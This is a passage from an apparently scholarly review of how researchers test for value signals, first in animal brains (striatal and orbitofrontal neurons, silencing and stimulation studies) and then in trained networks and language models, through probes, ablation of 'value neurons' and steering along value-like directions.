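The two groups also tested their methods on different kinds of drift. A disturbance in Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons fades to about a tenth of its size after ten trials ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), while one in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's never fades. This probably explains why including a neuron's recent firing removed the false positives in one set of simulations but not the other. Shin and colleagues matched their simulated neurons to real ones by the correlation between neighbouring trials,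 which reveals little about drift over the tens of trials in which animals learn.

Their results are mixed on whether values are being confused with choices. Depending on the area, 26 to 63 per cent of the action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, 13 to 43 per cent followed the difference, and 6 to 25 per cent followed both. The last figure could be low even if every neuron encoded action values, since only 32 per cent of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulated action-value neurons passed a similar test. Recordings from three monkeys gave similar results, which drift could not have produced because the offers varied randomly from trial to trial. Shin and colleagues conclude that most neurons carry a mixture of these quantities. If so, the question of whether a given neuron encodes value or choice may have no clear answer, although one can still ask which quantities the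 whole population carries.

### Value in the orbitofrontal cortex

Researchers have disputed the role of the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just behind the eyes, for longer. When monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, some neurons there track the value of one offer, others the value of the chosen offer, and others which juice the monkey chose. Many neuroeconomists, who study the brain mechanisms of choice, take this as evidence that the area puts all goods on a single scale of value so that the animal can compare them.

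Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally measures the worth of each item in units that apply to every kind of good. This sense of value differs from the expected future reward of reinforcement learning. They point out that better offers also attract more attention, prompt more vigorous movements and look different from worse ones, so a neuron that tracks any of these will correlate with value. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better offers, others fire less, and most show no relationship. One would expect the same pattern if the neurons simply identified the options, because in a set of three or four, some neurons would happen to respond most strongly to the best one.

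In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons' responses to a reward also depended on the alternative, and were stronger when the alternative was worse. This resembles a preference more than a value on a fixed scale, though neurons with a limited firing range could also be adjusting to the range of offers.

Hayden and Niv ask for stronger tests of whether a neuron encodes value. If it does, it should respond to a pair of cues that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice as it does to a single cue that promises 0.2. Its response should also stay the same when experimenters change an animal's preference without changing what the options are worth, for instance by making one more familiar. Hayden and Niv report that orbitofrontal activity changes in such cases.

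A neuron that encoded the amount of juice would pass the first test, so a convincing version would have to combine different goods. The second test needs a measure of worth that is independent of preference, and Hayden and Niv admit there may not be one. Researchers usually infer what an option is worth to an animal from what it chooses. The light seeker doesn't have this problem, because its experimenters could measure its distance from the lamp directly and so tell when the estimator was wrong.

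### Silencing and stimulating neurons

If the orbitofrontal cortex computes the values that animals compare, silencing it should disrupt their choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between different numbers of flavoured pellets and used light to silence the inner part of the area on half the trials. They measured each rat's indifference point, the ratio of pellets at which it chose the two flavours equally often. The average was 1.649 with this part active and 1.65 with it silenced, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The group had already silenced the outer part, also without effect.

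A result like this is convincing only if there is good evidence that the silencing worked. The journal initially rejected the paper over this point, according to the reviews published with it. But the same silencing did disrupt the same rats' performance on another task, which measured how hard they would work for a reward.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*. When they used light to silence the outer orbitofrontal area in seven mice choosing between two liquids, the mice made noisier choices, and their relative preference for the liquids shifted erratically from session to session. The same light had no effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein. The mice held still and smelled their offers, while the rats moved freely and saw theirs on screens, but it isn't clear whether these differences explain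 the conflict.

Neither result would settle whether the area carries a value signal. Stott and Redish (2015) point out in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that neurons are often active in tasks that don't require them. The hippocampus, for example, tracks a rat's location even in tasks the rat can do without a hippocampus. A value signal that isn't needed for one task might therefore guide behaviour in some other situation, and a signal that is needed may, like the relay neuron, do something unrelated to value.

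Stimulation can reveal more, because the kind of change it produces is some evidence of what the neurons do. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, showed monkeys two juice offers in turn. In earlier experiments, currents of 25 microamps or more had biased the monkeys' choices, as if they had altered the value of an offer. In this one, a current of 5 to 15 microamps had little effect during the first offer. During the second, when the monkeys could start comparing, it made their choices noisier without changing how much they valued one juice relative to the other.

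Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the area helps to compare values. They varied which side each juice was on, so a simple push to the left, as in the relay neuron, can't explain the earlier biases. The weak current did not slow the monkeys down or make them rely on habits such as repeating the last choice. But a monkey looking at the second offer also has to remember the first, and disturbing that memory at random could make its choices noisier without favouring either juice. The experiment therefore shows that the area contributes to the choice, but provides weaker evidence that it does so by comparing values.

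In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, Barack (2025) reviews the main alternative, that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the state of the task. Suppose one object brings food until the experimenter switches the food to another object. The animal can't see which rule applies and has to infer it. On this theory, the area represents such hidden facts, and value is only one of the features it represents for each state. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) favour a view of this kind, because animals don't need the area to choose between options whose value they have experienced directly.

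The effects of damage to the area are hard to explain under either theory. Monkeys with such damage learn which objects bring food as quickly as healthy ones, which is surprising if the area stores values. They do tend to keep choosing an object after eating their fill of the food it brings. Monkeys with extensive damage can also follow a strategy that requires keeping track of a hidden state, which is surprising if the area represents task states.

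Defenders of the value theory reply that the values used in choosing may differ from those used in learning. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because they can then dismiss any learning experiment as testing the wrong kind of value. Barack argues that each side tends to emphasise the findings that fit the computation it believes the area performs. Some researchers combine the two theories and propose that the area updates the values attached to task states.

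### Changing how the animal moves

The light seeker's weakness shows only when its movement changes. Experiments on value signals rarely test for such a weakness, and many keep an animal's movements as uniform as possible. In Ballesta and colleagues' task, the monkeys had to keep looking at the centre of the screen until they chose.

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, let monkeys look freely while choosing between drinks. Each drink had two bars, one showing its sweetness and the other the probability of receiving it. Of the 322 orbitofrontal neurons recorded, only about 10 per cent at any moment combined the sweetness and probability of the chosen drink, as a signal for its overall value should. Between 20 and 30 per cent tracked just one of these attributes. The neurons also tracked the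 attribute the monkey was looking at, and responded less if the other drink was better in that respect.

So a researcher who didn't record eye movements could easily misread these neurons. If a monkey usually looked first at the better drink, as both monkeys did when one drink was better in both respects, activity that depended on gaze could look like a signal of that drink's overall value. The orbitofrontal neurons only partly resemble the light seeker's estimator, because they carry information about how good the attribute is, whereas the estimator responds only to the lamp's direction.

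A direct test would change the coupling itself. Experimenters could reverse the controls with which a monkey moves a cursor towards a reward, or make the monkey approach a familiar goal by a new route. They would have to keep recording the supposed value signal as the animal adapted, because even a genuine estimate of future reward can be wrong just after such a change. A genuine estimate should recover with experience, whereas a signal like $E$ would stay wrong. Recovery wouldn't prove that a signal represents value, since a signal for distance could also recover. Experimenters would also have to show that the animal learns or chooses according to the signal.

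The evolved agents show that neither correlation nor removal is enough to identify a value signal, and nor is stimulation if the experimenter checks only that behaviour changes. But the agents don't help settle how many striatal neurons are false positives, because the estimator's correlation with success did not arise by chance from drift. They also have no bearing on Hayden and Niv's tests, or on whether the orbitofrontal cortex compares values, because they never had to choose between goods. Nor can they show how often the signals neuroscientists find in brains are of the same kind as the estimator.

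## Value signals inside trained networks

An artificial neural network is easier to experiment on than a monkey's brain, because researchers can record every number it computes, change any of them and run the same input again. But a large language model computes too many numbers for anyone to trace what each one does. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which dozens of layers revise in turn.

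Researchers usually look for a value signal in a hidden state by training a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether the model's answer will be right. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that when hidden states reveal what will happen later in a story, they may reflect planning or just information that helps with the current word.

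Poor probe accuracy is also weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information being probed for. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, built a small recurrent network that had to predict a signal partly controlled by its own actions. The network took its actions into account when predicting, yet a probe for recent action detected only 12.3 per cent of the moments just after the network had stopped acting. Researchers therefore also remove or alter the activity a probe picks out, much as neuroscientists silence or stimulate neurons.

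### Value outputs and decoded values

Some networks have a value signal because they are trained to estimate value. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained simulated agents to forage among nourishing and poisonous objects. Each agent's satiety ranged from 0 to 100 and fell steadily, and the agent died when it reached 0. The reward at each moment was the agent's current satiety. The agents learned by an actor-critic method, so each network had outputs for choosing movements and another for estimating value.

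In agents with neither memory nor a hunger sensor, the value output mostly followed the time left until the next meal. In agents with a hunger sensor, it closely followed satiety. It also followed satiety to some extent in agents with only memory, which must have worked out how full they were from what they had seen. Even so, the memory-only agents wasted more food by eating when nearly full than agents with neither. Only agents with a hunger sensor learned to wait in front of food until they had room for it. Information about satiety can therefore reach a value output without helping the agent waste less food.

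The value output and the movement outputs are separate readouts of the same layer, so deleting the value output from a fully trained agent would not change its movements. The light seeker's estimator has no effect on movement either, but unlike that estimator, the value output was used by the learning rule throughout training.

A decoded value has no such history unless researchers supply one. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, did so by using a probe's output to train the model it came from. Their method scores each answer by its advantage,

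$$A = R - b$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the success rate expected on that question. A right answer earns 0.8 if the model usually fails the question ($b = 0.2$), but only 0.1 if it usually succeeds ($b = 0.9$). In one common method, a critic about as large as the model itself estimates $b$, which roughly doubles the cost of training. Choi and colleagues instead estimated it with a linear probe on the model's hidden states. A small model trained this way averaged 50.1 per cent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.3 per cent with a separate critic and 25.8 per cent before training.

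The light seeker failed when selection favoured a high $E$. Here the estimate is subtracted from the reward, so the model gains nothing by raising it. The model writes two answers to each question, and the baseline for each comes from the hidden states of the other. When each answer supplied its own baseline, the average was only 40.7 per cent, probably because the subtraction then favours answers whose hidden states look like those of a failing attempt.

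Choi and colleagues kept retraining the probe as the model learned, and its accuracy stayed steady. Without retraining, probes can fail quickly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but applying a fixed linear transformation to the new hidden states restored it. The information was still present but encoded differently. In the light seeker's semantic drift, by contrast, the rule for computing $E$ stayed the same while $E$'s relation to the lamp changed.

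### "Value neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) asked which parts of a language model's hidden state hold information about success. Their probe was a small two-layer network that read the hidden state at one layer and estimated the chance that the finished answer would be right. They trained it to minimize its temporal-difference errors. The only reward came at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training pushed each estimate towards the next one and the last towards the outcome.

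Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state (the individual numbers that make it up) by the total strength of their connections into the probe, and disconnected the weakest. The probe predicted about as well from fewer than 1 per cent of the coordinates as from all of them. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

They tested most of these predictions before the model had written anything. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons scored 0.67 on average, where chance is 0.5. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one model it scored higher than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Before the answer begins, a good estimate of value is just an estimate of how hard the question is for that model, so anything that correlates with difficulty can look like one. For completed answers, the scores were mostly above 0.8.

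Removing value neurons gave more striking results. A model with seven billion parameters solved 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. Xu and colleagues then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero and retested it. For comparison, they removed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, or by Wanda, a method for choosing which parts of a network to remove. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after each removal.

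| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

Removing the value neurons from layer 2 also cut accuracy from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on a science test. Factual recall barely changed, with accuracy rising from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one test and falling from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other.

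### Could these neurons have another job?

The relay neuron in the evolved light seekers, which only passed on a sensor reading, would have produced a similar pattern. Removing it ruined light seeking but would not have affected a task that needed no left turns.

Two of Xu and colleagues' controls address part of this problem. The comparison with the next-token probe shows that removing the coordinates a probe relies on doesn't always do such damage, and the factual-recall tests show that the model can still produce sensible answers. But reasoning also takes more steps than recall. If the removal caused an answer-ruining error on 1 per cent of steps, a five-step answer would still avoid one 95 per cent of the time ($0.99^5$), but a 100-step derivation would do so only 37 per cent of the time ($0.99^{100}$). Damage unrelated to reward could therefore disrupt reasoning but leave factual recall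 largely intact. Testing the model on a long task that requires no reasoning, such as copying out several pages of text, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those whose activity is unusually large. The overlap is a problem because setting a coordinate to zero removes all of its activity, including any part unrelated to value. Suppose a coordinate's activity normally varies between 49 and 51 according to the chance of success. Zeroing it removes the constant 50 along with the signal of at most 1 in either direction, and later layers might fail because they depend on that constant. Replacing the activity with its average would remove only the signal.

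Xu and colleagues did compare the value neurons with four kinds of component that other researchers had found to be unusually large or important. Removing "massive activations" from layer 2 left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0 per cent, and the most harmful of the four removals reduced it to 65.8, still far above 37.0. So a few well-known outliers probably don't explain the result. A stricter control would match each value neuron with another coordinate of similar size. They acknowledge an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson but don't give its results.

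The value neurons are also in similar places in related models. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1 per cent in a base model with the top 1 per cent in a version further trained by reinforcement learning. Of the coordinates in either set, 28 per cent were in both, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance. The probe is therefore unlikely to be selecting coordinates at random, but unusually large coordinates might well stay in place too.

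To test for value more directly, researchers could record the activity of the value neurons on a problem the model will probably solve, then insert it while the model works on one it will probably fail. If the neurons carry an estimate of success that the model uses, the model should become more confident or check its work less. As a control, researchers would also need to make changes of equal size in random directions, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does when steering a robot's control network.

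### "Dopamine neurons" and temporal-difference errors

Xu and colleagues also looked for temporal-difference errors, which dopamine neurons appear to signal. They divided each answer into paragraphs and measured how often the model succeeded when it repeatedly completed the answer from the end of each one. If the success rate rose from 0.5 before a paragraph to 0.9 after it, the error was about $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. They then trained a probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the error was above 0.3 or below -0.3, and again a small fraction of the coordinates was enough.

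In the plotted examples, one of these "dopamine neurons" peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a mistake. Overall, predicted and actual errors match much more loosely, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.28 across layers in one model. Using the probe to choose among four possible continuations at each paragraph still gave an average accuracy on MATH500 of 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 for random choice and 67.3 for the best alternative.

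When Xu and colleagues removed the top 20 per cent of value neurons from earlier layers, the peaks and troughs in one dopamine neuron's activity moved, whereas removing 20 per cent at random had little effect. They take this to suggest that value neurons and dopamine neurons form one system. But removing the value neurons also severely damages the model's reasoning, so it probably disturbs much of what later layers do. They would need to show that the removal affects dopamine neurons more than other coordinates in those layers.

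A temporal-difference error is useful mainly for learning, and a language model's connections don't change while it writes. But the model can still learn in another sense, by responding to what has already happened in the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple game in which it chose left or right twice per round to earn points. It often found the best choices by trial and error.

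Researchers searched Llama's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learning program. When they switched it off, Llama scored fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make the choices look less like Q-learning, but that is a weak control if the feature was rarely active. In another task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a grid. Removing four features that matched the agent's temporal-difference errors made the predictions clearly worse, while removing four others barely affected them.

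These experiments suggest a plausible use for the error signal, but such a signal need not concern value. In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of named places. Some of its features matched the temporal-difference errors of a learner that predicts which places will come next.

### Pushing a signal up or down

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) both raised and lowered a signal. They used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. For the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average hidden state of the model Qwen3-8B before the dash from its average after the dash. They call the resulting direction in the space of hidden states the value axis.

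Activity along this axis was higher when the model was confident of its answers to competition mathematics problems, and dropped just before it changed course with a word such as "Wait". Raising the activity made these changes less common, and lowering it made them more common. Higher activity also made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether its answer was likely to be correct, and less often when asked whether it was incorrect, which rules out a general tendency to say "yes" as the explanation.

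It is less clear that the axis tracks success itself. Jiang and colleagues compared working code with altered versions. Activity along the axis was clearly lower when they shortened variable names to single letters, even though such code still works. Code with bugs or syntax errors was harder to distinguish from working code. The axis may therefore respond partly to whether code looks normal. However, the model might also be less likely to succeed when its code looks strange.

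The signal can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word each, such as "grapefruit". Activity along the axis was then highest on the preferred word in 36.2 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. When the researchers asked some of these models to use the word in variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when the researchers increased the activity. Using the preferred word is no reason to expect the code to work, so this looks like a false estimate of success that affected behaviour. The relay neuron never gave a false estimate of success, because its output served only to steer.

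Raising the activity on one of the options in a question did not make the model choose that option more often. The signal therefore seems to concern how well the model's attempt is going, not how desirable a thing is. Jiang and colleagues caution that they studied mainly one model and that their axis may include quirks of the guessing game.

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started from reward instead. They trained language models to walk through a maze made of emoji, with a ruler as the rewarded symbol and a rolodex as the punished one, and extracted a direction in the models' activity for moves that led to each. The two directions were nearly opposite. Pushing activity in the punished direction made models more negative about themselves, less certain and more likely to refuse requests. The effects remained when the researchers swapped the two emoji, so they don't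 depend on associations with rulers or rolodexes.

The same directions had these effects in models that had never seen the maze, which suggests that training drew on something already there. Their activity also distinguished right from wrong answers given with similar confidence. Han and colleagues call this a "functional welfare axis", but do not claim that the models feel anything. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, reports that the effects largely persist when ordinary training on examples replaces reinforcement learning. The axis may therefore reflect which moves training encouraged, whether through rewards or examples. Han also said in a discussion of the work that it was unknown whether the axis tracks the total reward along a path, as a value signal should.

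### From a light seeker to a language model

Agents that move around are more like the light seeker than a language model is. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained a recurrent network to reach goals in unfamiliar mazes while seeing only the squares around it. Ten patterns in its internal activity each correlated above 0.8 with features of its paths. Disturbing those patterns doubled the length of the paths and halved the success rate. But Jin and Jia had selected the patterns for how well they matched the paths, so it isn't surprising that the agent needed them to find its way. The experiment links the patterns to navigation but doesn't show that they represent value.

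Ye's small network shows how a loop through the world can preserve a signal. Ye trained two versions of the network to encode whether they were acting. In one, the actions depended on the network's own state, and in the other they were random numbers with matching statistics. Once the training signal was gone, a probe could still decode this with 94.9 per cent accuracy in the first version but only 53.9 per cent in the second. Ye concludes that such an encoding lasts only if it helps the network to predict. But the connections were frozen by then, so neither version could have unlearned anything. More likely, the loop kept supplying the first version with the information, as the light seeker's position does.

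Every token a language model writes feeds back into its input. If it has just written "Wait, that's wrong", a probe can detect trouble from those words alone. Jiang and colleagues saw the drop before the model changed course, which suggests that their axis doesn't depend only on such words. To test this further, researchers could insert "Wait" into a sound derivation or delete it from a faulty one. A signal that changed with the word, whether or not the mathematics was correct, would resemble $E$, which followed the sensors whether or not the lamp was near.

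Other differences also make it risky to apply conclusions about the light seeker to language models. The light seeker's estimator had almost no memory, while a language model can draw on all the text so far and might form an estimate of success that stays accurate across many ways of reaching an answer. The experimenters also selected the estimator for how well it matched closeness to the light, whereas nobody trained these language models to have value neurons or a value axis.

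Unlike the relay neuron, a single coordinate of a language model's hidden state may contribute to several computations at once. Some of Xu and colleagues' value neurons may therefore carry an estimate of success and also serve another function, so removing them would disrupt both.
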